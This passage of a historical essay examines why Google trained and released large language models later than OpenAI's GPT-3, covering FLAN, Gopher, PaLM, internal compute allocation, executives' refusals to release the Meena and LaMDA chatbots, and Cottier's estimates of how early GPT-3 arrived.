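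*Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) addressed that weakness in December. The team, which included seven people who had worked on the August paper, got language models to write intermediate steps on a "scratchpad" before answering. To add 29 and 57, for example, a model might write that 9 + 7 is 16, put down 6 and carry 1, and then write that 2 + 5 + 1 is 8. This greatly improved results on long addition and on working out what programs do. In January 2022, Google researchers published a related method, chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples in the prompt include the reasoning that leads to each answer. They tested it on LaMDA's models, among others.

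### FLAN beats GPT-3 without examples

In September 2021, between the programming and scratchpad papers, Google published its first direct comparison of this base model with GPT-3. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned the model to follow instructions and called the result FLAN. They took 62 existing datasets, for tasks such as translation and judging film reviews, and wrote ten templates for each that phrased the task in ordinary language, for example "Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative?" To test whether FLAN could follow instructions for an unfamiliar kind of task, they left every dataset of that kind out of the fine-tuning and then tested the model on those datasets.

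FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had examples in its prompt. On 10 datasets, FLAN without examples beat GPT-3 with them. The fine-tuning used about 246 million tokens, which by the usual rule takes about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the computation for pretraining.

The comparison favours FLAN because Wei and colleagues used separate data, where they had it, to choose the best-performing template for each dataset, and because GPT-3 had no instruction tuning. FLAN's base model was poor at following natural instructions and was probably weaker than GPT-3 overall. FLAN is therefore good evidence that Google could turn its model into something more useful than GPT-3 for many tasks, but it doesn't show that Google's pretraining had caught up.

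Instruction tuning helped the models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters on unseen tasks but hurt those with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the training tasks may have used up the smaller models' capacity. If Google had tried the experiment only on decoders smaller than T5, it would have concluded that the method didn't work.

### Gopher and PaLM

DeepMind had a model to rival GPT-3 before any of these papers appeared. It finished training Gopher in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Gopher is a dense decoder with 280 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens, the same number as GPT-3. The usual rule gives a training compute of about 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP, 1.6 times GPT-3's total.

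*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) described Gopher a year later. Gopher beat the best published results from other language models, including GPT-3, on 100 tasks, or 81% of those compared. Larger size had helped most with reading comprehension and factual knowledge, and less with logic and mathematics. Gopher is the strongest evidence that Google as a whole could match GPT-3 quickly, but it is weak evidence of what Google Brain would have done, because DeepMind, which built it, was still running largely on its own then.

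Google responded in April 2022 with PaLM (Pathways Language Model), a dense decoder with 540 billion parameters, trained on 780 billion tokens. Training took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, eight times as much as GPT-3. With a few examples in the prompt, PaLM beat the best earlier large models, including GPT-3, on 28 of 29 English-language tests. People from nearly all the earlier Google projects worked on PaLM, including Jacob Devlin from BERT, Adam Roberts from T5, Noam Shazeer from LaMDA, and William Fedus and Barret Zoph from Switch Transformer. So did Rewon Child, who had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI.

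### Seven months or twenty-three?

The length of Google's delay depends on which event counts as catching up:

| Date | Event | Months after the GPT-3 paper |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | DeepMind finishes training Gopher | 7 |
| May 2021 | Google announces LaMDA | 12 |
| August 2021 | Google publishes few-shot results for a dense 137-billion-parameter model | 15 |
| September 2021 | Google publishes FLAN | 16 |
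| December 2021 | DeepMind publishes Gopher, and Google introduces GLaM | 19 |
| January 2022 | Google publishes the LaMDA paper | 20 |
| April 2022 | Google publishes PaLM | 23 |

The seven-month figure measures the time from GPT-3's publication to the end of Gopher's training. OpenAI must have finished training GPT-3 before publishing it, but Patterson and colleagues date the training only to 2020. If it ended between January and May, Gopher finished training seven to eleven months after GPT-3. The gap between their publications was longer, at nineteen months, mostly because DeepMind said nothing about Gopher for a year.

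For Google outside DeepMind, the dates are less certain because Thoppilan and colleagues don't say when they trained LaMDA. The base model existed by August 2021, so this part of Google had a model trained with as much computation as GPT-3 within about fifteen months of GPT-3's release, and possibly within a year. PaLM was its first dense model that was clearly better at GPT-3's own kind of task without instruction tuning. GLaM, a sparse model, had beaten GPT-3's average scores four months earlier.

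Training dates are better evidence of Google's ability than publication dates, and they show that both parts of the company could build a GPT-scale model soon after GPT-3 appeared. The response looked much slower from outside. By June 2021, Google had published no paper on a dense language model of its own much larger than T5, although DeepMind had finished one 25 times T5's size six months before.

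After matching GPT-3, Google fell behind OpenAI again. PaLM took more computation to train than any earlier language model whose training had been made public, but OpenAI regained the lead with GPT-4 in March 2023. Cottier and colleagues cite estimates of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 7 × 10^24 FLOP for PaLM 2, which Google released two months later.

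## Why did Google not train a GPT-3 first or release its chatbots?

Google had enough chips and text to train a model like GPT-3 by early 2020, so the reason it didn't must lie mainly in what its researchers wanted to do and how the company allocated its computers. Its failure to release Meena and LaMDA needs a separate explanation, because executives decided what the public could use, while researchers chose many of the experiments at Google Brain. The evidence about the releases is also better, since the chatbots' developers asked for permission several times and executives refused. Most of the evidence about training is outside opinion or the recollections of people who later left Google for start-ups.

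### Did Google Brain believe in scaling?

In July 2020, two months after the GPT-3 paper, Gwern Branwen argued in an online discussion that OpenAI's rivals could easily afford such a model but lacked "the courage of their convictions". Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* puts the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million. It also notes that GPT-3 took only about twice as much computation as OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program.

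In Branwen's view, Google Brain was "entirely too practical and short-term focused" for expensive speculation. It might pay for a model like GShard, but mostly because it expected to use the result in a product such as Google Translate. DeepMind thought that general intelligence would require rebuilding the brain's functions one by one, and Google's money meant it didn't have to hurry. OpenAI had far fewer people and less secure funding, so it could not win by DeepMind's methods and had more reason to bet everything on scaling up simple networks.

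Google's projects only partly fit this description. GShard was a translation system, and Google was using BERT in Search a year after publishing it. But the Switch Transformer was a research model with no obvious product use, and Meena began as one engineer's side project.

Others in the discussion disagreed with Branwen. One replied that Google had trained T5, which was roughly eight times larger than GPT-2, only about half a year after GPT-2, and had concluded that size was a key part of progress. This person would not be surprised if Google produced a trillion-parameter model before the end of the year. Google trained one that October, the sparse Switch Transformer.

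Another participant argued that a company didn't have to believe in the scaling hypothesis to build larger models. Everyone could see that bigger models worked better, and each cost under $5 million, so ordinary commercial reasons were enough. Nvidia had trained an 8.3-billion-parameter model almost as an afterthought, and Microsoft had trained a 17-billion-parameter one, apparently to test its training software. If this is right, Google would have reached GPT-3's size one paper at a time, at most a few years after OpenAI.

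Branwen answered that a few years decides who gets there first. Companies can also go a long time ignoring an obvious way to beat their competitors. Many could have trained the kind of image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, but nobody did until the computing cost only about $1,000. By late August 2020, nearly three months after the GPT-3 paper, Branwen knew of no new dense model even as large as Microsoft's.

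The argument about ordinary commercial reasons depends heavily on how much GPT-3 cost. Cottier later estimated about $49 million, including trial runs. A manager might approve $5 million for a somewhat better product, but would want a stronger reason to spend ten times as much.

Someone else asked whether there was at least a 30% chance that Google was right and the extra performance wouldn't be worth the money. One reply accepted those odds but called it crazy not to spend a billion dollars on the other 70%, since the prize was a trillion-dollar technology. The bet would pay off on average even if the chance of success were only one in a thousand. But they had already seen GPT-3, whereas a manager at Google in 2019 had no comparable evidence that the prize existed.

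Branwen also has to account for Jeff Dean, who had favoured larger networks since long before OpenAI existed. Dean told the Dwarkesh Podcast about an early Google Brain project that trained a network on 10 million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos, using 16,000 processor cores in 2,000 computers. One of the network's units came to respond to pictures of cats. The network was probably 50 times larger than any before it, and it beat the best earlier result by 60% on a test with 20,000 image categories. Dean took this as a reason to keep scaling up. He was speaking in 2025, after scaling had worked, but the 2017 mixture-of-experts paper, which he co-wrote, had already set a goal of a trillion parameters.

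Google Brain therefore had a leader who believed in much bigger networks. That doesn't mean the leader expected a plain network, trained only to predict text, to pick up new tasks from a few examples. The 2017 paper proposed reaching a trillion parameters by leaving most of them unused for any given word, which differs from OpenAI's approach.

In a 2022 update, Branwen wrote that both of Google's laboratories had "moved enormously towards scaling" since May 2020, DeepMind fairly quickly and Brain perhaps more slowly, despite Dean's enthusiasm. Branwen now thought constraints from the top of the organisation were probably the bigger problem, because the laboratories seemed unable to ship products and researchers kept leaving for start-ups.

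This update corrects Branwen's 2020 forecast that DeepMind would go on studying the brain piece by piece for another decade or two, and that most laboratories would be too stubborn to follow OpenAI until it was too late. DeepMind finished training Gopher five months later. But a laboratory that changes course soon after seeing GPT-3 may well have doubted scaling before then, so Branwen could still be right about what Google believed in 2019.

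### How Google Brain shared its chips

David Luan led engineering at OpenAI when it built GPT-2, then spent about a year leading Google's work on large language models and helping to run Google Brain. He left in January 2022 to start Adept, an AI agent company. In *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a 2024 episode of the Latent Space podcast, Luan blames the way Google Brain organised research.

Brain gave its researchers credits to spend on chips, at prices that rose and fell with demand. Luan calls this system the Brain Credit Marketplace. Anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to stop their own work. Researchers mostly wrote papers in small groups of friends, and research leaders didn't usually close weak projects to give their computers to strong ones.

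Luan thinks that if Google had given Noam Shazeer half of its TPUs, it would have "destroyed" OpenAI. While OpenAI was scaling up GPT-3, Luan woke up every day worrying that Shazeer, who had talked publicly about a trillion-parameter model, would get there first.

According to Luan, OpenAI had also begun by letting researchers choose what to work on. It turned to a few very large bets partly because it had to offer recruits something other than a smaller Google Brain. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, kept telling colleagues that data centres would one day cover the world, but even at OpenAI the direction became clear only when results came in.

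OpenAI was also willing to publish work that wasn't new in the usual sense. Luan, who helped lead author Alec Radford finish the GPT-2 paper, remembers that it described the model in about a paragraph. He and Radford expected senior researchers to hate the paper and complain that it had no novelty. Few researchers at a laboratory where reputations depend on new ideas would give up their chips so that a colleague could scale up an old design.

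Luan's explanation is plausible, but he is only one witness, and he already knew the outcome when he gave it. He also joined Google after OpenAI had published GPT-3, so he didn't see how Brain allocated its chips in 2019, when Google would have had to decide to train such a model first.

Google's researchers could sometimes get a great deal of computing. The Meena team used a full TPUv3 pod for a month, and GShard's dense baseline was trained on one for about six weeks. GPT-3 would have needed a pod for 84 days, plus trial runs. That is a much larger request, but one pod is far less than half of Google's TPUs. The credit system probably made a GPT-3 harder to start at Google, but not impossible.

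Yi Tay, who joined Google at the end of 2019, describes the same freedom more favorably in Latent Space's *The 10,000x Yolo Researcher Metagame*, also from 2024. He says some large projects came more or less from the top, but researchers could work with almost anyone they liked and use their own share of computing for their own ideas.

Tay's example is UL2, a 20-billion-parameter language model that he trained as a personal project. He began working on it during the December break in 2021, when hardly anyone was around, and accidentally left it running for a month. He believes it was the largest model Google had released by then. Getting approval to release it was easy because Google had already released T5, and Tay could present UL2 as a larger follow-up.

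One person could therefore train a model almost twice the size of T5 in his spare time. GPT-3 is nearly nine times the size of UL2, and a run that large would have needed many people to agree that it was worth doing. Tay's recollections suggest that few would have agreed. When he arrived, research on Transformers was mostly about translation, perplexity and fine-tuning models such as T5 and BERT, and few-shot learning became a subject only after GPT-3. The papers Google published at the time fit his account.

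Tay describes Google Brain as less businesslike than Branwen does. Tay's manager, Quoc Le, was more of a friend than a corporate boss, and they sometimes chatted about artificial general intelligence. Branwen had allowed for this, writing that Le's group "occasionally surprises you". If people at Brain talked about general intelligence and still didn't build a GPT-3, short-term thinking can't be the whole explanation. They may not have expected next-word prediction to lead to general intelligence.

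### Shazeer's plan to pay for scale

Shazeer did expect a great deal from next-word prediction. He later said that he was already proposing a dense model with 100 billion parameters in 2018. In *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (Shazeer and Wang, 2023), an interview with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, he explains how he hoped to fund much larger models.

Shazeer had been working on better network designs and algorithms when it struck him that "the biggest thing is just scale". He wanted to spend a billion dollars, or even a trillion, where people were spending a million. To justify that, he needed to show that language models had a hugely valuable use. He considered code generation and conversation, which he calls the world's most popular pastime.

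Daniel De Freitas had already built a chatbot at Google as a "20% project", Google's name for work employees do on their own ideas in a fifth of their time. Shazeer thought it was very good and joined the project. They moved the chatbot to giant models, and it became what Shazeer called an "internal viral sensation".

Shazeer also wrote a memo predicting that Meena could replace Google's search engine and bring in trillions of dollars, according to International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*. For comparison, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $283 billion in 2022. This account of the memo is third-hand, from people who told The Wall Street Journal about it, but it matches what Shazeer himself has said about the need for a valuable application.

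Google agreed to train LaMDA, Meena's successor, but not to let the public use it, as he wanted. LaMDA took slightly more computation to train than GPT-3, so by 2021 the company was willing to pay for a dense model of this size, and only its refusal to release the model was holding the project back.

Google's refusal to release its chatbots may also have made large models harder to justify, because a company has less reason to pay for a bigger model if it doesn't launch the applications that would make the model valuable.

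OpenAI had the opposite incentive. It needed investors' money, so it showed them its models despite the risk of an embarrassing answer, while Google already had the money and could only lose from a bad demonstration. Luan told Latent Space that he flew to Seattle with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to demonstrate GPT-2 to Microsoft's leaders in the last meeting before Microsoft invested $1 billion. The version he showed was only a day or two old and behaved differently from the one he had practised with. He had prepared examples, but he was up all night worrying because he knew he would have to let Microsoft's chief executive type in anything he liked.

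### Refusals to release Meena and LaMDA

The fullest account of what happened to the chatbots is Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, which carries The Wall Street Journal's reporting from March 2023. De Freitas began the project around 2018, when he was an engineer at YouTube. He and Shazeer later pushed Google to open the chatbot to others in several ways:

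| Date | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| About 2020 | Release Meena, if only in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2 | Google's leadership refuses |
| From 2020 | Build LaMDA into Google Assistant, the company's voice assistant | The Assistant team experiments with it, but executives don't allow a public demo |
| May 2021 | Present LaMDA at Google's annual conference | Google plays two prerecorded conversations |
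| May 2022 | Release a version of LaMDA at the conference | Google considers it and decides against it |

Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, told reporters that Google refused the first request because its leaders thought Meena didn't meet the safety and fairness standards in the company's AI principles. Google had announced these seven principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a US military project to identify possible drone targets. Communications Today also cites three people with knowledge of the process who said Google considered Meena too risky to release. Google confirmed that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that the company had barred wider releases for various reasons.

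There is therefore little doubt that Google refused, or that it gave safety and fairness as reasons. It is less clear how much its other interests mattered. Current and former employees told reporters that executives also worried about Google's reputation and about search advertising, which brought in most of the company's revenue. Shazeer similarly complains in the interview with Andreessen Horowitz that large companies face too much "brand risk" to "ever launch anything fun". But most of the employees spoke anonymously, and Shazeer was by then running a competing company.

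A chatbot could have hurt Google's search advertising whether it worked badly or well. If it had said something vile, Google might have lost the trust of users and advertisers. Some employees had this risk in mind from the start, because Microsoft had withdrawn a chatbot in 2016 after users provoked it into supporting Hitler. If Google's chatbot had worked very well, people might have stopped looking at pages of links and the advertisements on them. Shazeer's best argument for Meena was that it could replace search, which would have alarmed anyone whose job was to protect search.

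Google also depends on other people's websites. A chatbot that summarizes many pages in a paragraph sends those pages fewer visitors, and executives wanted to introduce such answers without upsetting the sites' owners.

The May 2021 demonstration was a late addition to the conference. Researchers prepared the two conversations only days beforehand, after showing LaMDA to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive. By then Shazeer and De Freitas were growing frustrated. When they took steps to leave, Pichai asked them to stay and continue with LaMDA, but he didn't promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and set up Character, a company whose chatbots play famous people and stock characters. Shazeer later said they had decided they would "probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

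The story about May 2022 comes from Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google fired that year after he published conversations with LaMDA and claimed that it was sentient. Lemoine says that Google dropped the planned release because his conclusions were causing controversy inside the company. Google says that his concerns had no merit and that he broke its employment and data security policies. Lemoine had a personal stake in the story, so his word alone is not enough to show that he stopped the release.

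### The "Stochastic Parrots" dispute

In late 2020 Google fell out with Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its work on the ethics of AI, over a paper they wanted to publish with other researchers on the risks of large language models. The paper became known as "Stochastic Parrots" because it described language models as systems that stitch words together by probability, without reference to their meaning. Its subtitle was "Can Language Models Be Too Big?"

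Google blocked the two from publishing the paper, according to Communications Today. Gebru said Google fired her for refusing to retract it and then complaining about this in an email to colleagues. Google denied firing her and said the research wasn't rigorous enough. The dispute soon became national news, according to Tech Brew's *How Google’s 2021 AI ethics debate foreshadowed the future* (2023). In May 2021 Google promised to double the size of its AI ethics group, and a week later Pichai presented LaMDA.

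Fox Business reports that controversies, including arguments over bias and accuracy, made Google's executives wary of showing AI to the public. But the "Stochastic Parrots" dispute began about half a year after the GPT-3 paper, so it can't be why Google didn't train a model like GPT-3 first. The dispute also seems to have come after the decision not to release Meena. It may have made executives more nervous about LaMDA, but Google still trained that model.

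Google's position was awkward because it was holding back a chatbot as too risky while telling its ethics researchers that their paper on such risks wasn't good enough. When Lemoine claimed that LaMDA was sentient, Gebru and Mitchell (2022) pointed out in *We Warned Google that people might believe AI was sentient* that they had foreseen this. Lemoine worked in Google's Responsible AI organisation and knew what kind of program he was talking to, so if he could believe it was sentient, many members of the public could too.

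### Was Google right to be cautious?

Google's tests of LaMDA support the decision not to put it into a popular product. Even after fine-tuning, 4.8% of its replies broke the safety rules. Google Assistant had over 500 million monthly users. If each had received one reply a month from LaMDA, 24 million of those replies would have been unsafe at that rate. The real number might have been lower, because some testers were trying to make LaMDA misbehave, but even a tenth of that would have been a serious problem.

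Later chatbot releases confirmed the risk. In February 2023, Microsoft limited its new Bing chatbot after users reported false and sometimes unhinged answers. That same month, Google announced Bard, based partly on LaMDA's technology. Bard made a mistake in a promotional video, and Google's market value fell by $100 billion in a day, according to Tech Brew. That was about two thousand times Cottier's estimate of what GPT-3 cost to develop, though some investors may have been reacting to Microsoft's lead rather than to the mistake.

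Google employees had found worse problems when they tested Bard before its release. Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) quotes one who called it "a pathological liar". Another found that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third said its answers about scuba diving could get people killed.

Google released Bard anyway in March 2023, which is the best evidence that safety wasn't the only reason it had held LaMDA back. Google said that LaMDA had become safer and more accurate over the years, but Bard was still plainly unreliable. The larger change was outside Google. In 2020, the company had seen a clear risk in releasing a chatbot and hardly any in waiting, but ChatGPT then showed that people wanted such a product and would use a rival's if Google didn't offer one. A spokesman told reporters that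 Google often reassesses its conditions for releasing products, and that with so much excitement about chatbots it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect.

Caution is easier to defend for a product with hundreds of millions of users than for a small trial. Shazeer and De Freitas had once asked only to let outside researchers try the chatbot, and a few hundred experts could have done little harm with it. OpenAI, by contrast, released GPT-2 in stages and gave a limited number of people access to GPT-3. Branwen writes in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that GPT-3 drew public notice only once people could experiment with it live. By refusing even a limited release, Google gave up an early chance to learn from outsiders what its models could do and where they failed.

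Google was slow to offer the public a model that could write freely, though it was quick to use models that read text. A chatbot's mistake looks like a statement by Google, while a ranking model's mistake puts the wrong page at the top of a list. Google was using BERT, which is a Transformer, in Search by October 2019, before most people had heard of OpenAI. Critics have sometimes made its caution sound more general than it was. Advisor Perspectives (2023), for example, describes the Transformer as spending years in "relative hibernation" while Google struggled to turn its research into services.

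Some of Google's leaders have since accepted that the company had to change. Demis Hassabis, who runs the merged Google DeepMind, has acknowledged that the period leading up to the merger was a wake-up call, according to Fortune (2026), which describes the company as getting back to a "shipping culture". Google co-founder Sergey Brin came out of retirement and by 2023 was working with the company's AI researchers at the office three or four days a week. In December 2025, he said that staying retired would have been "a big mistake" (Fortune, 2025). Both men spoke after ChatGPT's success and had an interest in showing that Google had recovered, so their remarks are weak evidence about what it should have done in 2020.

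When Shazeer left Google in 2021, he criticised the company for being too cautious about releasing products based on large language models, according to Fast Company. He returned in 2024 under a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion and helped lead Gemini, Google's main family of models, until he left for OpenAI in June 2026 (Moyo, 2026, *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*).

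## How much of Google's work was a response to OpenAI?

Researchers cite the earlier work they built on, so citations show some of what Google and OpenAI took from each other. But a team may cite a rival's paper that came out after the team had finished its own experiments, or leave out one that changed its plans. What a team copied into its model is better evidence of influence than its citations.

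### What GPT-1 took from Google

OpenAI borrowed from Google first. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues wrote that GPT-1 largely followed the original Transformer. For its decoder-only layout, they cited the model that Liu and colleagues had built at Google to write Wikipedia articles. They also acknowledged that Dai and Le had pretrained LSTMs in a similar way, but thought LSTMs could handle only short stretches of text.

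OpenAI may have gained some of this knowledge by hiring people from Google. Ilya Sutskever worked at Google until 2015, and in 2014 he published an encoder-decoder method for translation there with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. Rafal Jozefowicz, lead author on Google's 2016 study of billion-parameter LSTMs, also moved to OpenAI. In April 2017, Jozefowicz, Sutskever and Alec Radford trained an LSTM to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and one of its units came to track whether a review was favourable. That project was a forerunner of GPT-1, and Jozefowicz had already seen at Google how much a language model gains from size. But Google had published the main methods behind GPT-1, so OpenAI could have built it without hiring anyone from Google.

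### How closely BERT followed GPT-1

Devlin and colleagues wanted to show that BERT was better than GPT-1 because of its new training tasks and not some other difference. They therefore made many design decisions to keep BERT "as close to GPT as possible". The smaller BERT is the same size as GPT-1, and the two networks are nearly identical except that each token in BERT can also draw on later words. Like GPT-1, BERT uses GELU rather than ReLU as its activation function. Both models trained for a million steps, though each of BERT's steps covered four times as many words. BERT trained on the same collection of books, plus Wikipedia.

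Devlin and colleagues even took GPT-1 into account in their scoring. They left out one of the GLUE tests "to be fair to OpenAI GPT". The test was so flawed that every system submitted had done worse than always guessing the most common answer.

BERT also drew on other work. Besides Dai and Le, its developers credited Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder, who fine-tuned a pretrained language model to classify text in early 2018, and ELMo, which combined LSTMs reading in both directions. BERT's masking task goes back to a 1953 reading test in which people fill in missing words. Google could have reached something like BERT from these sources and its own Transformer, but the team started from GPT-1's method, changed the training tasks, and published four months after OpenAI.

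### Google's later models

T5 took less from OpenAI directly. Raffel and colleagues name GPT-2 as one of three inspirations for their way of putting many tasks into one format. They also tried OpenAI's method of choosing training text, which was to use web pages that Reddit users had recommended. They first looked for such pages in C4 and found only about 2 GB of text, so they filtered a year of web crawls and got 17 GB. A model trained on the 17 GB set scored 84.0 on GLUE, compared with 83.3 for C4, and the two tied on SuperGLUE. But the set was about 40 times smaller than C4.

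The T5 paper also tested OpenAI's left-to-right design, which did badly. For the claim that larger models trained on more data often perform better, it cited eight works, four from Google and one from OpenAI. T5's baseline network copied the dimensions of the smaller BERT, which had copied them from GPT-1. In 2021, the smallest standard Switch Transformer still had the same 12 layers and 768 numbers per token. These dimensions mattered little to the results, but they show the influence of GPT-1 on later Google models through BERT and T5.

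Meena's developers used GPT-2 mainly for comparison. Adiwardana and colleagues compared Meena's 2.6 billion parameters and 341 GB of training text with GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters and 40 GB. They also tested DialoGPT, which Microsoft had built on GPT-2. Meena used the encoder-decoder approach of Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, with blocks from Google's Evolved Transformer. Some of the test questions came from a chatbot that Vinyals and Le had described in 2015, and Le also worked on Meena. GPT-2 may have encouraged the team to try a larger model, but Google was interested in neural chatbots before the first GPT existed.

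Of these projects, GShard was the least influenced by OpenAI. Lepikhin and colleagues include one sentence on GPT-3 in their review of related work, right after one on Google's own 69-billion-parameter sparse model from 2017. According to Patterson and colleagues, Google trained GShard in April 2020, the month before OpenAI published GPT-3, so GPT-3's publication can't have prompted the project, and the team must have added the sentence about it late.

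OpenAI gave the Switch Transformer team a better argument for an idea Google already had. Noam Shazeer, one of the paper's three authors, had been trying since 2017 to add parameters without adding computation. The paper's citations alone would suggest far more dependence on OpenAI. Fedus and colleagues open by calling large-scale training an effective path to powerful language models, and all three works they cite for this are OpenAI's: GPT-1, the scaling laws and GPT-3. They then describe the scaling laws for model size, data and computation and write that, "heeding these results", they will investigate a fourth factor, the number of parameters at a fixed amount of computation. Their main comparisons, however, were with T5 and older mixtures of experts.

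LaMDA kept Meena's purpose and main quality measures but was much more like GPT-3, which OpenAI had published after Meena and before LaMDA. Google dropped Meena's encoder and trained LaMDA on general text as well as conversations. OpenAI's papers also inspired Google's study of model size.

Google took even the purpose of PaLM from OpenAI. It built the model to learn how scale affects few-shot learning, the ability that had made GPT-3 famous, and tested it on 29 of the benchmarks OpenAI had used. Google's main contributions were in engineering, including software that could train one model across two TPU pods.

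The table ranks the seven models from least to most dependent on OpenAI.

| Google's model | What it took from OpenAI | What came from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| GShard | Almost nothing | Google's translation research and mixtures of experts |
| Meena | A yardstick for size and data | Google's earlier chatbot and encoder-decoder work |
| Switch Transformer | Arguments for scale | T5 and Google's mixtures of experts |
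| T5 | One inspiration for its format, and several ideas to test | BERT's training method and the original Transformer |
| LaMDA | Decoder-only design and reasons to study size | Meena's purpose and quality measures |
| BERT | Training plan, size and many details | The Transformer and masking |
| PaLM | Purpose, basic design and tests | Google's chips and training software |

The order is a judgement, and LaMDA and BERT could change places. BERT matters more than its row suggests, because T5 and the Switch Transformer descend from it. Whatever Google took from GPT-1 in 2018 reached those later models through BERT, though their developers borrowed little from OpenAI directly.

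### People who moved from OpenAI to Google

David Luan and Rewon Child worked at OpenAI before joining Google's language model projects. They probably brought practical knowledge of how to train such models, which is hard to get from papers. But Luan joined Google after OpenAI published GPT-3, and Child worked on PaLM, which came out nearly two years after GPT-3, so neither can have given Google the idea before GPT-3.

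Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, left OpenAI for DeepMind in October 2019 and later became the last-listed author of the Gopher paper. He told Ben Cottier that people who worked on Gopher had begun scaling up language models soon after his move. They wanted the models for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Irving said that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

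DeepMind's effort therefore began before GPT-3 appeared, but perhaps not independently of OpenAI, since Irving had just come from there. Irving didn't specify what supplied the push, which could have been the paper, the publicity that followed or private knowledge of GPT-3 before publication. The timing doesn't help much either, because DeepMind trained Gopher for 920 hours (about 38 days) in November and December 2020, which left more than five months after the GPT-3 paper to change the plan.

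We can infer little about Google Brain from Irving's statement, because Brain had different reasons for building language models. It worked on translation and chatbots, so it didn't need a safety programme to justify them. If DeepMind needed a push even after it had started, Brain may have needed a bigger one, but its closer ties to Google's products could also have led it to larger models without one.

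### When would someone have expected a GPT-3?

In his 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, Cottier used three methods to estimate how early GPT-3 was. He asked when a well-informed person, just before OpenAI published GPT-3, would have expected a model trained with that much computation to appear.

The first extends past trends in training computation. Cottier took a chart from Epoch AI, cut it off just before April 2020, and noted when each of five trend lines would reach GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

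| Trend | Months after May 2020 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, whole deep learning era | 17 | 40% |
| Language models, recent era of large-scale training | 9 | 20% |
| All AI models, whole deep learning era | 33 | 20% |
| Exceptionally large models | 22 | 10% |
| All AI models, recent era of large-scale training | 75 | 10% |

Multiplying each delay by its weight and adding the results gives 24.9 months, or June 2022.

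That method predicts an average model, though, and the models that use the most computation are always ahead of the average. Cottier noticed that language models often took about ten times as much computation as the trend predicted, so for the second method he looked for the date when the trend for language models would reach a tenth of GPT-3's computation. That date was late July 2020, only two months after the GPT-3 paper.

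The third method relies on a researcher who had trained large language models at an AI safety laboratory. The researcher thought GPT-3 had "probably pushed other labs in this direction about a year earlier". Cottier took that to mean an expected date of May 2021.

He then combined the three:

| Method | Expected date | Months after GPT-3 | Weight | Months × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trend | June 2022 | 25 | 30% | 7.5 |
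| Upper range of the trend | July 2020 | 2 | 50% | 1.0 |
| One expert | May 2021 | 12 | 20% | 2.4 |
| Weighted average | April 2021 | | | 10.9 |

GPT-3 therefore came about 11 months early. Cottier's 90% interval is 5 to 17 months, or October 2020 to October 2021, though his text gives the later date as October 2022. He had allowed each of the three dates an error of 10 months either way. If the errors are independent, the error in the average is

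√((0.3 × 10)² + (0.5 × 10)² + (0.2 × 10)²) ≈ 6 months

which gives the same interval.

### How solid are the 11 months?

The interval is too narrow. Cottier warned that the first two methods use the same data, so their errors are not independent. The 10-month figure is also a standard deviation, calculated from four of the five trend projections. One standard deviation either side of the mean covers only about 68% of a normal distribution. A 90% interval needs 1.64 standard deviations, which widens the result to roughly 1 to 21 months even if the errors are independent.

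The original interval also excludes July 2020, the date Cottier trusted most. The three methods disagree by almost two years, and averaging them hides this. GPT-3 was two years early if judged by the average trend, but hardly early at all if it was the kind of outlier that turns up regularly.

The 75-month projection has a smaller effect. Cottier left it out when calculating the standard deviation but kept it in the average. Without it in the average, the first method gives about 19 months instead of 25, and the estimate of how early GPT-3 arrived falls from 11 months to nine.

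The expert was speaking informally and added that it was "a bit hard to know for sure". The expert was also guessing how much GPT-3 sped up other laboratories, while Cottier wanted to know when people expected a GPT-3. The answers to those two questions would be the same only if the other laboratories had been about to do what observers expected.

A more basic problem is that the trend lines include OpenAI's earlier models and Google models built partly in response to them, such as BERT, so the trends can't show how fast language models would have grown without OpenAI. If GPT-1 and GPT-2 led other companies to train larger models, then without OpenAI, the first model trained with as much computation as GPT-3 would have come later than the trends suggest.

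Publication dates may also understate OpenAI's lead. An OpenAI employee said in an interview that the company had held back the GPT-3 paper for months. Cottier guessed, with low confidence, that training finished in October 2019, the month Google published T5. But Patterson and colleagues, who had figures from OpenAI, date the training to 2020.

### Did GPT-3 speed Google up by six months?

Cottier separately guessed that GPT-3 sped up work on scaling language models at both Google and DeepMind by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. He started from the 11 months and shortened the estimate partly because interest in pretrained language models had been growing since GPT-1 and BERT, and the computation trends didn't fully capture that growth. His other reason was that Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked with models like BERT, told him GPT-3 was impressive engineering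 but not surprising. He widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about either laboratory's plans in 2020.

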